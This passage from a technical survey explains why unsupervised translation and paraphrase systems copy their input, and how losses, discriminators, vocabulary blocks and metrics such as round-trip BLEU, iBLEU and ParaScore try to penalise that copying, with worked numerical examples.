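From French to English, a round of training without noise barely improved on the dictionary the system had started from. Lample and colleagues write that without noise the system "merely learns to copy input data", which is somewhat too strong, since a system that copied whole sentences would score close to 0.

Removing the noise also did more harm than removing the denoising objective, especially when translating from English to French. The comparison is imperfect because the system without the objective still had noise in its back-translated inputs. It still suggests that reconstruction without noise is worse than no reconstruction, as one would expect if noiseless reconstruction teaches copying.

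Dropping the denoising objective isn't a general solution. When Lample and colleagues removed it from their 2018 Transformer system, English-to-French BLEU fell from 25.1 to 0. Kim and colleagues instead reduced its weight gradually, from full weight at the start to a tenth over the first 100,000 updates, and then to zero by update 300,000.

### Untranslated words in finished systems

The systems Kim and colleagues trained still copied parts of their input. Their best German-English model produced "Since the first Besichtigung", leaving the German word for a viewing untranslated. The English output for a Russian sentence about establishing the identity of a woman who had given birth contained three Russian words and a mistranslated ending, "have been established by the dolphin". Their Chinese-English model, which scored 1.5 BLEU, left one sentence entirely in Chinese except for the word "and".

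Kim and colleagues traced the problem to the encoder, the half of the network that reads the input. The decoder, which writes the output, receives only the encoder's vectors and a marker for the output language. If those vectors show that the input is Russian, the decoder can continue in Russian. The standard software made this easy by adding a language vector to every input word. When they removed these vectors from the encoder, the BLEU score for Russian-to-English translation rose from 4.3 to 11.9.

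This is a large gain from a simple change, and it fits the result of the case-conversion experiment. In both cases, hiding the input language from the decoder made translation more likely. But the evidence for reduced copying is indirect, because it consists of BLEU scores and examples rather than counts of copied words.

### Penalising output in the wrong language

Liu, Chronopoulou and colleagues did count copied words. They used the copying ratio, a measure that Liu, Wang and colleagues had introduced in 2021:

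copying ratio = output words copied from the input / all output words

In an English-French run on Multi30k, the back-translation loss fell quickly while the copying ratio rose to a high level and stayed there. A patience rule based on that loss would have favoured the later checkpoints, which copied their input.

The copying ratio needs no reference translations, so a developer without labels could track it as well. But the right value depends on the languages and is not zero. The ratio also can't show whether a copied word is correct. Liu, Wang and colleagues checked this by measuring the share of copied words that are missing from the reference. This error rate was 27.6% for the mBART system and 17.4% for the system that started from random parameters.

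To reduce copying, the 2023 paper adds a language discriminator, a small classifier that learns to recognise the language the model is about to write. It needs no parallel data, because the language of every training sentence is known. For a batch of English sentences, training goes through four steps:

1. The program damages the sentences, and the translation model learns to restore them.
2. The classifier receives the vector from which the model generated the first word of each restored sentence, and learns to label it as English. This step does not change the translation model.
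3. The model translates the original sentences into French. The classifier, now fixed, uses the vector for the first French word to estimate the probability that the output is French.
4. The model translates the result back into English, and the program updates the model to reduce the combined loss.

The combined loss is

back-translation loss + λ × (−log p(French)),

where p(French) is the classifier's estimate and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The program then does the same with a batch of French sentences. Liu and colleagues apply the penalty only to the first word because it influences all the later ones.

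Unlike the back-translation loss, the penalty can correct the outward translation directly, because the classifier's input is the vector the model uses to choose the first word rather than the word itself. Small changes in the model's parameters do change that vector.

Liu and colleagues tried six weights on Multi30k. The table shows each model's German translation of "a man in an orange hat starring at something." (the misspelling is in the data) and its results on the whole test set.

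| λ | Output | BLEU, English to German | Copying ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a man in an orange hat staring at something. | 0.22 | 87% |
| 0.01 | ein mann in an orange hat starring at something. | 15.78 | 42% |
| 0.1 | ein mann in an orange hat gerade etwas bei etwas. | 25.91 | 14% |
| 1 | ein mann in einem orangefarbenen hut spielt bei etwas. | 27.96 | 12% |
| 10 | ein mann in einem orangefarbenen hut spielt bei etwas. | 24.35 | 14% |
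| 100 | eine frau in einem orangefarbenen hut spielt bei etwas. | 20.66 | 12% |

Without the penalty, the model returned the English sentence with the spelling corrected, much as it had been trained to do in the denoising task. With λ = 0.01, seven of the nine output words came from the input. With λ = 1, only "in" came from the input, and it is also a German word. The sentence was still wrong, because "spielt" means "plays". With λ = 100, the output referred to a woman instead of a man.

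The copying ratio was 12% for both λ = 1 and λ = 100, although BLEU differed by more than seven points. From English to French, the ratio was 5% at both weights, while BLEU fell from 42.74 to 30.65. A developer without reference translations could therefore use the ratio to rule out the smallest weights, but not to find the best weight.

The gains were much smaller on news text, where Liu and colleagues had up to 50 million sentences per language and used λ = 1 throughout. Each cell gives the result without the penalty, then with it. The copying ratios are averages over both directions.

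| Language paired with English | Copying ratio | BLEU from English | BLEU into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 18% → 19% | 20.51 → 20.40 | 25.99 → 25.85 |
| French | 23% → 25% | 22.87 → 21.22 | 25.88 → 26.92 |
| Russian | 11% → 11% | 14.10 → 13.49 | 16.92 → 16.12 |
| Chinese | 29% → 24% | 6.36 → 6.80 | 4.28 → 4.69 |
| Kazakh | 57% → 42% | 1.80 → 2.03 | 1.59 → 1.70 |
| Gujarati | 68% → 52% | 2.12 → 3.55 | 0.54 → 0.64 |

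The penalty reduced copying where there was a lot of it. For German, French and Russian, it made little difference to copying, and BLEU fell in five of the six directions. For Kazakh and Gujarati, copying dropped by about 15 percentage points, but the translations remained almost useless. Only the English-to-Gujarati gain clearly exceeds the margin of error.

In the Kazakh examples, the system with the penalty replaced copied words with mistranslations. Given a sentence meaning "Actually, I have no objection", the original system returned it in Kazakh, while the system with the penalty wrote an invented word followed by "I have no idea". It turned another sentence, about people working in agriculture, into one about family members who had been in the area for two years.

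Liu and colleagues explain that a model must learn which language to write in and which words correspond. The classifier teaches it only the first. That was all the model lacked on simple captions in similar languages, but for Kazakh and Gujarati it lacked both, so the penalty mostly replaced copied sentences with wrong translations. A falling copying ratio is therefore poor evidence that such a run is improving.

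### Restricting the vocabulary, the decoder or the encoder

Other remedies restrict the model's output or the information its decoder receives. Kim and colleagues warn that these restrictions may also harm training, partly because sharing parameters between the languages limits overfitting.

The most direct way to prevent copying is to restrict the output vocabulary. *Multilingual Denoising Pre-training for Neural Machine Translation* (2020), the paper that introduced mBART, describes a system that, for the first 1,000 steps of back-translation, cannot output tokens (words or pieces of words) whose frequency in the target-language text is below 1%. The system scored 10.0 BLEU from Nepali to English and 8.2 from Sinhala to English, compared with 0.5 and 0.1 for an earlier pretrained model. But the paper attributes these gains to pretraining and gives no results without the block, so the block's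 contribution is unknown.

Blocking tokens is easiest when the languages use different scripts. French and English share many word pieces, so a block has to let through much of what a copying model would write. A strict block would exclude names and rare words that belong in a correct translation. This may be why the developers lifted the block after 1,000 steps. By then, the model's back-translations should mostly be in the right language, so training on them should reinforce translation instead of copying.

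A milder approach leaves training unchanged and discourages copying during translation. Liu, Wang and colleagues multiplied the output probability of every word in the input by 0.7, so the model copies a word only when it is confident. This lowered the error rate among copied words from 27.6% to 16.8%, about the same as the system without pretraining, and hardly slowed translation. But they chose the 0.7 factor by BLEU on parallel development data. They also used the method in a supervised system that already translated well, and it would do less for a model that gave translations almost no probability.

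Separate decoders restrict copying more permanently. *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation* (2017) uses one encoder for both languages but a separate decoder and vocabulary for each. The word "chair" therefore has one vector as an English word and another as a French word meaning "flesh". The English decoder has only ever produced English, so it has little opportunity to output French.

When Lample and colleagues stopped sharing the decoder in their 2018 Transformer system, it lost only half a point of BLEU in each direction between English and French. Replacing the shared word vectors with vectors trained separately for each language and then aligned had a larger effect, lowering BLEU from English to French from 25.1 to 22.0. The shared vocabulary that makes copying easy therefore adds about three points for these two languages. It should add less for languages with different alphabets,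 which have few word pieces in common, but the paper didn't test this.

The 2017 system of Lample and colleagues is instead designed to hide the input language from a shared decoder. A discriminator learns to identify a sentence's language from the encoder's vectors, while the encoder learns to produce vectors that the discriminator misclassifies. This is almost the reverse of the method in the 2023 paper, where the classifier helps the decoder produce clearly French or clearly English output. Without this adversarial training, BLEU fell by 3.4 points for English-to-French translation and by 5.3 for French-to-English (see the ablation table above). The method requires developers to train a second network in alternation with the translator.

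Lample and colleagues recognised that matching the two languages' vectors as a whole does not ensure that each sentence matches its translation. The decoder can still write a valid sentence that means something else. They expected back-translation to limit this problem, but a system that swapped meanings consistently in both directions would still recover the original sentence.

Kim and colleagues found an error of this kind in one of their German-English systems. The system translated a headline about Munich and "Vier Karten" ("four maps") as "Austrailia 1856: Eight things that can keep your way to the UK". The output is nearly all English, so none of the restrictions on language would have caught it. Before translation training, the model had learned to fill gaps in text, and "four" and "eight" fit the same gaps. It could not learn from the monolingual text or from back-translation which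 of them corresponded to "Vier". Kim and colleagues suggest that comparing spellings can partly solve this for related languages, but not for languages with different alphabets.

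## Adding fluency and length penalties to the round-trip score

Besides changing the model or the way it trains, developers can change the score by adding a penalty when the sentence in the middle of the round trip doesn't look like real text in the target language. Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2019) developed a detailed version of this idea in *An Effective Approach to Unsupervised Machine Translation* and reported in footnotes how simpler versions failed.

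Artetxe and colleagues needed the score to tune a phrase-based translator. This kind of system rates each candidate translation by a weighted sum of component scores, such as the probability of each phrase translation, the fluency of the result and the number of words. Tuning means choosing the weights. Developers normally search for the weights that give the highest BLEU on parallel validation data, but Artetxe and colleagues wanted to search using only monolingual text.

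### Four losses with equal weight

Let E be a set of English sentences and F an unrelated set of French ones, with 2,000 sentences in each. As before, EF translates English into French and FE does the reverse. The criterion is a loss, so lower is better:

L = L_cycle(E) + L_cycle(F) + L_lm(E) + L_lm(F)

The cycle loss is the round-trip score turned upside down, with BLEU running from 0 to 1:

L_cycle(E) = 1 − BLEU(E, FE(EF(E)))

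The French sentence about the crowded street, which scored a BLEU of 75.1 after the round trip, would have a cycle loss of 0.249, while a copied sentence would have a loss of 0.

The other two losses use a language model, which estimates the probability p of each word from the words before it, in this case the previous four. The model's per-word entropy on a text, written H, is the average of −log₂ p over all the words. Predictable text has a low entropy. English words are very improbable in French, so a French language model gives copied English a high one. The loss compares the translations with real French:

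L_lm(E) = LP × max(0, H(F) − H(EF(E)))²

LP is a length penalty with one factor for each language:

LP = LP(E) × LP(F), where LP(E) = max(1, length of FE(EF(E)) / length of E)

LP stays at 1 unless a round trip makes the text longer. For the French sentences, the same formulas apply with the languages exchanged.

### A formula that contradicts its description

The language-model loss is positive only when the translations have a lower per-word entropy than real French, meaning they are more predictable. If their entropy is higher, H(F) − H(EF(E)) is negative and the loss is 0. Artetxe and colleagues describe the opposite, writing that the loss will "penalize higher per-word entropies in machine translated text".

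An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose real French has an entropy of 7 bits per word and LP is 1.

| Text in the middle | Bits per word | Loss as printed | Loss with the two terms exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good French translation | 7.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Copied English | 14 | 0 | 49 |
| Bland, repetitive French | 5 | 4 | 0 |

As printed, the formula does not penalize copied English. A system that copied in both directions would also have a cycle loss of 0, so its total would be 0, the lowest possible value. If the terms were exchanged, the same system would receive a very large penalty.

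The published conference version contains the same mistake. The paper's first author reprinted that version in a doctoral thesis, *Itzulpen automatiko gainbegiratu gabea* (Artetxe Zurutuza, 2020), where the formula has the same order and contradicts the same preceding sentence.

The error is almost certainly in the printed formula. In a footnote, Artetxe and colleagues explain that they added the length penalty because the system had been inserting predictable words to lower the entropy of its output. Under the printed formula, lowering the entropy would never have reduced the loss, and could have raised it. The text alone doesn't show for certain what their program computed, but they have released the code, and anyone who reuses the criterion should check it there. The rest of this discussion assumes the corrected order, H(EF(E)) − H(F).

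### Why the penalty has a floor and a length factor

Artetxe and colleagues first tried the simpler approach of minimising the entropy of the translations directly. In early experiments on English and Spanish, this was very unstable. The search tended to improve either the round trip or the fluency at the expense of the other, and the researchers found the two very difficult to balance.

One likely reason is that low entropy is only desirable up to a point. Real sentences contain names, numbers and unexpected words, and a system that replaces them with common words keeps lowering the entropy while its translations get worse. Comparing the translations with real text limits how far the loss can fall, because a translation gains nothing from being more predictable than genuine French. Squaring the difference also penalizes large gaps disproportionately more than small ones.

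The next problem was that the system added needless tokens, such as quotation marks, that looked natural in context and lowered the average entropy per word. When Artetxe and colleagues used the total entropy of the text instead, the translations became too short. They describe both problems in terms of perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the entropy in bits, so the two rise and fall together.

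In an invented example that shows why both problems arise, each ordinary word takes 8 bits and each quotation mark takes 1 bit.

| Translation | Words and marks | Total bits | Bits per word or mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 10 | 80 | 8.0 |
| With two added quotation marks | 12 | 82 | 6.8 |
| With three words missing | 7 | 56 | 8.0 |

The total favours the version with missing words. Artetxe and colleagues kept the average, which favours the padded version, and added the length penalty to discourage padding. They needed no separate penalty for short output, because back-translation usually can't recover missing words, which raises the cycle loss.

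The length penalty compares the length of the original sentence with that of its round-trip translation, and ignores the length of the intermediate translation. This avoids penalising a language for needing more words than another. But if the intermediate translation contains extra quotation marks and the return translation removes them, the two lengths match and the penalty has no effect.

The penalty can also fail when the marks survive. In the example, LP would be 12/10 = 1.2. But if real text has 7 bits per word, the padded translation is below that level, so its language-model loss is 0 and stays 0 when multiplied by 1.2. The two marks lower the round-trip BLEU from 1 to 0.81, which adds 0.19 to the cycle loss. Without padding, the language-model loss would have been (8 − 7)² = 1, so padding still lowers the total. If the unpadded translation had been only 0.3 bits above real text, its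 loss would have been 0.09 and padding would have raised the total. Artetxe and colleagues don't report how much padding remained with the penalty.

Other text-rewriting systems had the same trouble with length. *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer using Language Models as Discriminators* (2018) describes a system that changes the style of a sentence, for example from negative to positive. Its developers found that the language model preferred short sentences, so they divided the loss by length. That alone would encourage padding, but they also fixed the length of each output to match its input. This prevents both shortening and padding, but it would be too strict for translation, where a correct output often has a different number of words.

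He, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *A Probabilistic Formulation of Unsupervised Text Style Transfer*, give a more general account of why a language-model penalty leads to bland output. Let q(y | x) be the probability that the system turns x into y, and p(y) the probability of y under the language model. The usual penalty is the average of −log p(y) over the system's outputs. The cheapest way to reduce it is to produce the single most probable sentence every time. Their objective instead penalises the difference between the two distributions:

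KL(q, p) = −H(q) − average of log p(y)

Here H(q) is the entropy of the system's choices for a given input, which is high when the system spreads its probability over many outputs. Subtracting it rewards variety, which counteracts the tendency to produce one stock sentence. Like the floor in the 2019 criterion, this term limits how much the score can reward predictability.

### Tuning one direction at a time

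To minimise their loss, Artetxe and colleagues adapted a standard tuning method called minimum error rate training, or MERT. The basic method works as follows:

1. The system translates each validation sentence and keeps a list of its N best candidates.
2. For each weight in turn, the program calculates which value would give the best overall result if the system had to choose from these lists.
3. It makes the single change that helps most, and repeats until no change helps.
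4. The system translates again with the new weights, adds the new candidates to the lists, and goes back to the second step.

This takes much more computation for a round trip, because each of the N outward translations has N possible return translations. With N = 100, each sentence would have 10,000 candidates. Artetxe and colleagues therefore tuned the weights of one direction while keeping the other's fixed, and alternated between the two until neither changed. Each search then needs only N candidates per sentence.

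They note that this procedure is guaranteed to reach a local optimum, where tuning either direction alone can't reduce the loss further. The guarantee applies only to the loss, and translation quality may peak at a different point.

Unlike back-translation, this search adjusts the weights for the outward translation according to the round-trip output. It can do this because MERT needs no gradients. The adjustment favours outward translations that are easy to reverse.

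However, the search has few ways to exploit this because it adjusts only a small set of weights. The possible translations of each phrase come from a fixed table, so no setting of the weights can produce an elaborate code that the table doesn't contain.

Some copying is still possible. To help with names, Artetxe and colleagues added scores to the table that favour pairs of words with similar spellings. A high weight on those scores would make the system prefer words that look like the input, which often translate back to the original. The corrected language-model loss would penalise such words when they are unusual in the target language.

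### How much the tuning helped

Artetxe and colleagues do not compare results with and without their tuning criterion. Their phrase-based system scored about 2 BLEU more than earlier unsupervised ones, but along with the new tuning, it added the spelling scores and a different way of rebuilding the phrase table from the system's own translations. *Bilingual Lexicon Induction through Unsupervised Machine Translation* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2019) uses the same criterion in building dictionaries. Its method raised average accuracy from 74.9% to 78.9%, but the paper does not test the tuning separately either.

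Their previous system gives a rough idea of how much tuning without labels can achieve. *Unsupervised Statistical Machine Translation* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2018) tuned each translation direction on 10,000 sentences back-translated by the opposite direction, alternating for ten rounds. This was a heuristic, with no joint loss for the two directions. The first column of results below shows how much the tuning improved their initial unsupervised system over the default Moses toolkit weights. The second shows how much worse it was than tuning on parallel data, in a system whose phrase table came from parallel text.

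| Direction and test year | BLEU gain over default weights | BLEU lost compared with parallel tuning |
|---|---|---|
| French to English, 2014 | 1.01 | 0.72 |
| English to French, 2014 | 2.09 | 0.64 |
| German to English, 2014 | 0.87 | 2.16 |
| English to German, 2014 | 0.05 | 0.87 |
| German to English, 2016 | 0.20 | 2.31 |
| English to German, 2016 | −0.10 | 1.67 |

Label-free tuning clearly helped for French but hardly at all into German. A developer without reference translations could not have told these two cases apart.

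The default weights are not entirely label-free either. Marie and Fujita (2018) point out in *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Initialized by Unsupervised Statistical Machine Translation* that people chose them by hand to work well for European languages, and that they might do very badly for more distant ones. In their unsupervised German-English system, tuning on parallel data gained 1.9 BLEU over the defaults in both directions. Most of the advantage remained when they used the phrase-based systems to start training neural ones. The final neural systems scored 28.8 instead of 26.7 into English, and 21.6 instead of 20.0 into German.

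The 2019 system also ended with the default weights. After the initial tuning, Artetxe and colleagues rebuilt the phrase table three times. They tuned the weights again after the first two rebuilds but used the Moses defaults after the third, because these had proved "more robust during development". They say the earlier tuning was "strongly beneficial" but give no figures. Tuning may have helped more at the start because the first phrase table, which they derived from word vectors, was unlike the tables for which people had chosen the defaults, while the last one was more typical.

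The criterion therefore did not set the final weights or decide when to stop. The number of rebuilds was fixed in advance, as it had been in 2018. In the 2018 system, the third rebuild lowered BLEU from 26.13 to 25.87 for French to English but raised it from 17.30 to 17.43 for German to English, so no single number of rebuilds was best for both. For the neural stage of the 2019 system, Artetxe and colleagues ran 60 iterations and combined the checkpoints from every tenth iteration, so they didn't have to choose between them.

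### Penalising overlap with the input

A more direct way to penalise copying is to measure it. The following example is invented. Let R be the round-trip score from 0 to 1, and O the share of output words that also occur in the input. The new score is

S = R − λO,

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. A good translator has R = 0.60 and O = 0.10, since names and numbers should stay the same. A system that copies everything has R = 1.00 and O = 1.00. The good translator wins when

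0.60 − 0.10λ > 1.00 − λ,

which means that λ must be greater than 0.40/0.90 = 0.44. Now add a system that uses an invertible code, such as spelling every word backwards, with R = 0.98 and O = 0.

| λ | Good translator | Copying system | Invertible code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.40 | −1.00 | 0.98 |

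The code scores higher than the good translator at every penalty weight λ. Its lead is 0.38 + 0.10λ, so a stronger penalty increases it. The penalty rules out copying, which is one invertible code, but leaves all the codes that share no words with the input.

A high weight can also reward a system for misspelling names. Suppose another system translates as well as the good translator but misspells every name, which lowers its overlap to 0 and its round-trip score to 0.55. It beats the good translator when λ is greater than 0.5. With these numbers, only weights between 0.44 and 0.50 would rank the good translator above both the copying system and the one that misspells names, and even then the invertible code would come first.

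### What a fluency test can and can't catch

Words spelled backwards are easy to recognise as bad English, so a language model can exclude that code. Let D be the number of bits per word by which the output exceeds real text in the target language, with a minimum of 0. Adding it gives

S = R − λO − μD,

where μ is a second weight. The next table continues the invented example with λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.1. It also includes a code that turns each French sentence into a fluent but unrelated English one.

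| System | R | O | D | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good translator | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Copying system | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6 | −0.10 |
| Words spelled backwards | 0.98 | 0 | 8 | 0.18 |
| Fluent, unrelated sentences | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 |

The good translator now beats both the copying system and the backwards code. The fluency test could have dealt with copying by itself, because with λ = 0 the good translator beats the copying system whenever μ is greater than 0.40/5.5 ≈ 0.07. An overlap penalty therefore adds little when a language model can easily tell the two languages apart.

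The fluent code still ranks first, whatever the weights. It could be one of the arbitrary sentence matchings mentioned earlier, in which each French validation sentence is paired with its own English sentence. "Une photo d' une rue bondée en ville" might become "The committee will meet again on Tuesday", and translating back would recover the French by looking up the pair. Every output is a genuine sentence, so the code passes any fluency test.

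This code book also gives the 2019 criterion its lowest possible value. Both cycle losses are 0 because every sentence returns unchanged. Together, the English outputs are exactly the English validation set, so their entropy equals that of real text and the language-model losses are also 0, whichever order the formula's terms are in. The lengths match too, so LP is 1. A real translator gets a worse total because it almost always loses some wording.

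A translator is unlikely to learn an arbitrary list of pairs. The phrase-based system couldn't represent one by adjusting its weights. A neural network that memorised one would fail on new sentences, and a developer can test for that without labels. The more likely danger is a wrong rule that also applies to new sentences, like the swap of "four" and "eight" described earlier.

Artetxe and colleagues' 2018 system made errors of this type. It translated a French sentence about the *Sunday Telegraph* as one about "The Times of London", and it changed 34 heads of state to 32. Both outputs were plausible English. Artetxe and colleagues added spelling scores to their 2019 system partly to prevent such errors, and the errors did not recur in the examples from that system. Spelling scores connect the two languages, which a separate language model for each language can't do.

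Martindale, Carpuat and colleagues call such output "fluently inadequate" in *Identifying Fluently Inadequate Output in Neural and Statistical Machine Translation*. It's especially troublesome because a reader who doesn't know the source language has no reason to doubt it.

### Choosing a weight without labels

A penalty needs a weight, λ, which developers would normally choose by checking which value gives the best translations. That check requires references, and choosing the weight with the highest penalised score is no substitute. Since O is never negative, R − λO can only fall or stay the same as λ rises, so this method would always give λ = 0 and remove the penalty.

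Giving every part the same weight, as the 2019 criterion does, is still a choice of weights. The cycle loss can't exceed 1, while the language-model loss has no upper limit. Their balance also depends on the unit of entropy. Changing from bits to natural logarithms divides every entropy by 1.44 and every squared difference by 2.08, so the same weights give the penalty less than half its former influence.

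A more principled way to set the weight is to derive it from probability theory. In the objective of He and colleagues, the reconstruction term and the penalty are both logarithms of probabilities, and the derivation gives them equal weight whichever base both logarithms use. In practice, they still multiplied the penalty by an adjustable λ, because the penalty's strength varied with the dataset, the amount of training data and the type of language model. They kept the checkpoint that scored best on their objective on validation data, which requires no labels. Scores from runs with different λ are comparable only if the developer recalculates them with the same λ.

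Developers can find a lower limit for λ by testing the score on a system that they know to be useless. A copying system takes no effort to build, and its R and O are both 1. For any real model, R and O are also measurable without labels, and the model beats the copying system when

λ > (1 − R) / (1 − O).

For the good translator, this is the 0.44 from above. An early checkpoint with R = 0.30 and O = 0.05 would need a weight above 0.74. With a weight that works late in training, copying can therefore still outscore an early checkpoint, so developers should base the limit on the weakest checkpoint they would want to keep. The same test works for a fluency penalty, or for any other failure developers can imitate. For the fluent code, it would show that no weight is high enough. It doesn't protect against failures developers haven't thought of.

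The upper limit is harder to find, because it depends on how much overlap a correct translation should have. In the human English-German references mentioned earlier, 8.5% of the words were copies, but the share will differ for other languages and types of text. Developers can make the exact weight matter less by penalising only the excess over a reasonable level. The language-model loss works this way, so its weight has no effect once the translations are as predictable as real text. Developers can measure that level for fluency on monolingual text, but for overlap they would have to guess it or estimate it from some translations.

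Another option is to choose settings using languages that have parallel data. Artetxe and colleagues made their design decisions on Spanish and English, and used no parallel data for French or German during development. This is reasonable for related languages, but settings don't always transfer. With a weight of 1, the language discriminator described earlier worked well on image captions but brought little or no benefit on news text.

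Marie and Fujita think that, while a large parallel training set is expensive, people can translate the small number of sentences needed for tuning at a reasonable cost. A hundred sentences were too few for Lample and colleagues to tune 15 weights, but choosing between a few values of one weight is much easier. Even a few dozen translated sentences would expose the fluent code, because its output would share almost nothing with the references.

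## Rewriting within one language, where some copying is correct

When a system translates between languages, a copied sentence is nearly always wrong, and a language model can usually detect it because it is in the wrong language. Neither is true of rewriting within one language, where a correct output shares many words with the input and the input is already fluent. Such rewriting includes paraphrasing, which expresses the same meaning in other words, and style transfer, which changes the manner of a sentence, for example by making it more formal or removing an insult.

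Suppose a system should turn "This is a damn good idea for the whole team" into "This is a good idea for the whole team". Every word of the correct output occurs in the input, so the overlap penalty λO described earlier would subtract as much from its score as from that of an unchanged copy, while a score for preserved meaning would be higher for the copy. A high weight λ would also reward a system for replacing harmless words such as "idea" and "team".

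### Copying outscores trained paraphrasers

Copied input scores poorly against a reference translation, but it can score well against a reference text in the same language. In *Polly Want a Cracker*, Mao and Lee (2019) scored unchanged inputs as if they were paraphrases and compared the results with the best published systems.

| Dataset | BLEU of the best published system | BLEU of the unchanged input |
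|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 45.74 | 65.26 |
| Quora questions | 43.54 | 41.59 |
| MSCOCO captions | 44.0 | 19.0 |

On the Twitter dataset, copying the input still beat the best system even with the first 42% of each sentence cut off. Copying did badly on MSCOCO, which treats separate captions of the same photograph as paraphrases, because those captions share fewer words. Developers therefore need to measure how well copying scores on each dataset.

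### Subtracting overlap with the input

Sun and Zhou (2012), in *Joint Learning of a Dual SMT System for Paraphrase Generation*, had already proposed a score that penalises copying. Their system paraphrases English by translating it into Chinese and back, so a perfect round trip is a failure. For an output c, an input s and reference paraphrases r, the score is

iBLEU = α × BLEU(c, r) − (1 − α) × BLEU(c, s),

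where α sets the balance between matching the references and differing from the input.

In an invented example, the input is "what is the best way to learn french quickly ?" and the reference is "what is the fastest way to learn french ?"

| Output | BLEU with reference | BLEU with input | iBLEU, α = 0.8 | iBLEU, α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the input | 39.3 | 100 | 11.4 | −58.2 |
| how can i find a fast way to learn french ? | 35.1 | 24.8 | 23.1 | −6.8 |
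| my neighbour painted her fence green . | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary BLEU prefers the copy to the paraphrase. With α = 0.8 the paraphrase wins, but with α = 0.3 the unrelated sentence does.

Only BLEU(c, r) needs reference paraphrases as labels. The penalty compares the output with the input, which is always available. But the penalty alone gives the best possible score to any sentence that shares no words with the input.

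Sun and Zhou used a collection with four English translations of each Chinese sentence, taking one as the input and the other three as references. They tuned their system for several values of α, and two annotators judged 100 outputs for each value, giving 200 labels per question.

| α | BLEU with references | BLEU with input | Labelled "almost same" wording | Labelled "same meaning" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
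| 1 | 30.75 | 53.51 | 62 | 114 |
| 0.9 | 28.28 | 48.08 | 23 | 92 |
| 0.8 | 27.39 | 35.64 | 20 | 91 |
| 0.7 | 23.27 | 26.30 | 9 | 60 |

Below 0.6, the sentences became "completely incomprehensible". Even with three references per sentence, a strong penalty on copying destroyed the meaning.

### Replacing the references with a fixed model

Niu, Yavuz and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Paraphrasing with Pretrained Language Models*, removed the need for references. They measured meaning with BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts using vectors from BERT, a pretrained language model that takes each word's context into account. If B is the BERTScore between input and output, and S is their BLEU overlap on a scale from 0 to 1, the new score is

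BERT-iBLEU = 5 / (4/B + 1/(1 − S)).

The score falls to 0 as S approaches 1, however high B is. When two human raters agreed on which of two paraphrases was better, BERT-iBLEU scored that paraphrase higher 68.9% of the time, compared with 45.3% for BLEU and 39.4% for iBLEU.

On Quora questions, copying the input scored 0 on BERT-iBLEU, and the researchers' best system scored 83.1. On iBLEU, copying came first with 24.3, while their best system got 9.6. But the iBLEU figures appear to contain an error. All seven in the table equal 0.9 × BLEU − 3.04, within rounding, so copying received the same penalty as every other system. The 3.04 is a tenth of 30.4, the BLEU score of the inputs against the references, which suggests that the program compared the input with the reference instead of with the output. With α = 0.9, the correct iBLEU for copying would be 17.4. The best system could not exceed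 12.7 even if its output had no overlap with the input, so copying would still beat it.

BERT-iBLEU is less suitable when the correct change is small. Removing "damn" from the sentence about the team leaves an overlap of S = 0.71, so if B is 0.98, the score is 0.66. A looser rewrite with B = 0.90 and S = 0.20 would score 0.88, although it changes more of the sentence than necessary and preserves the meaning less well.

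In *On the Evaluation Metrics for Paraphrase Generation*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022) examined how much change people want in a paraphrase. Among English paraphrases with similar meanings, human ratings rose with distance from the input up to about 0.35, on a scale where 0 is a copy. The correlation between ratings and distance was 0.64 below that threshold and 0.02 above it. Their metric, ParaScore, therefore stops rewarding extra change at 0.35.

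To test it, they added copied inputs to the English dataset and gave them a human rating of 0. BERTScore's correlation with the ratings fell from 0.49 to 0.32, while the correlation for the reference-free version of ParaScore stayed at about 0.50. *AutoMetrics* (2025) still describes this version as suitable when there are no references. However, the threshold came from human ratings of paraphrases, and removing one swear word changes only about a tenth of a sentence.

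Niu and colleagues also blocked copying while the model generated text. When the model writes a word from the input, their algorithm can forbid the word that came next in the input, but only for one step. The forbidden word can still appear later, so "apples and oranges" can become "oranges and apples". The algorithm applies each rule with a probability of 50%, because applying every rule would force drastic changes.

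### Stopping by similarity and entropy

Style transfer, unlike general paraphrasing, can draw on a collection of text in the target style. Jalota, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues used one in *Translating away Translationese without Parallel Data* to make translations read more like text originally written in English. Nobody has the same text in both forms, so they needed a way to choose checkpoints without references. Their data, from European Parliament proceedings, contained about 96,000 sentences of original English and about as many translated from German and Spanish.

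At each validation step, the program rewrites translated sentences and calculates two quantities:

- B, the BERTScore between input and output, which measures how much of the content remains.
- H, the mean per-word entropy of the output under a language model that the researchers trained on original English.

The paper doesn't print the combined validation formula. Its training loss gives similarity and fluency equal weight, so a simple version would be

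V = H + (1 − B),

with lower values better. The patience was 15.

During training, the similarity loss compares vectors from the system's own encoder, which changes with every update. If the encoder began giving all sentences nearly the same vector, any output would appear to preserve the meaning of any input. Even without such a collapse, a similarity of 0.95 could mean different things at different checkpoints. Jalota and colleagues therefore used an external, pretrained BERT model for validation. It gives a more stable measure because training doesn't change it, and its scores are not used in the training loss.

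The language model is less independent because the training loss also uses it. The system can learn to produce any text to which that model assigns high probability, which also improves the validation score.

The next table gives the test results of two systems. The self-supervised system trains on pairs of similar sentences that it finds in the two collections. The joint system adds the similarity and language-model losses, and its checkpoint was chosen using the criterion above. The accuracy is that of a separate classifier at telling the rewritten sentences from original English, so 50% would be chance. The values of H come from the reported perplexities, and B = 1 for the unchanged text by definition.

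| Text | Classifier accuracy | B | H in bits | V | Unchanged, of 10,304 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translations, unchanged | 79.6% | 1.00 | 6.76 | 6.76 | 10,304 |
| Self-supervised system | 71.0% | 0.94 | 5.22 | 5.28 | 1,186 |
| Joint system | 56.0% | 0.90 | 5.28 | 5.38 | 280 |

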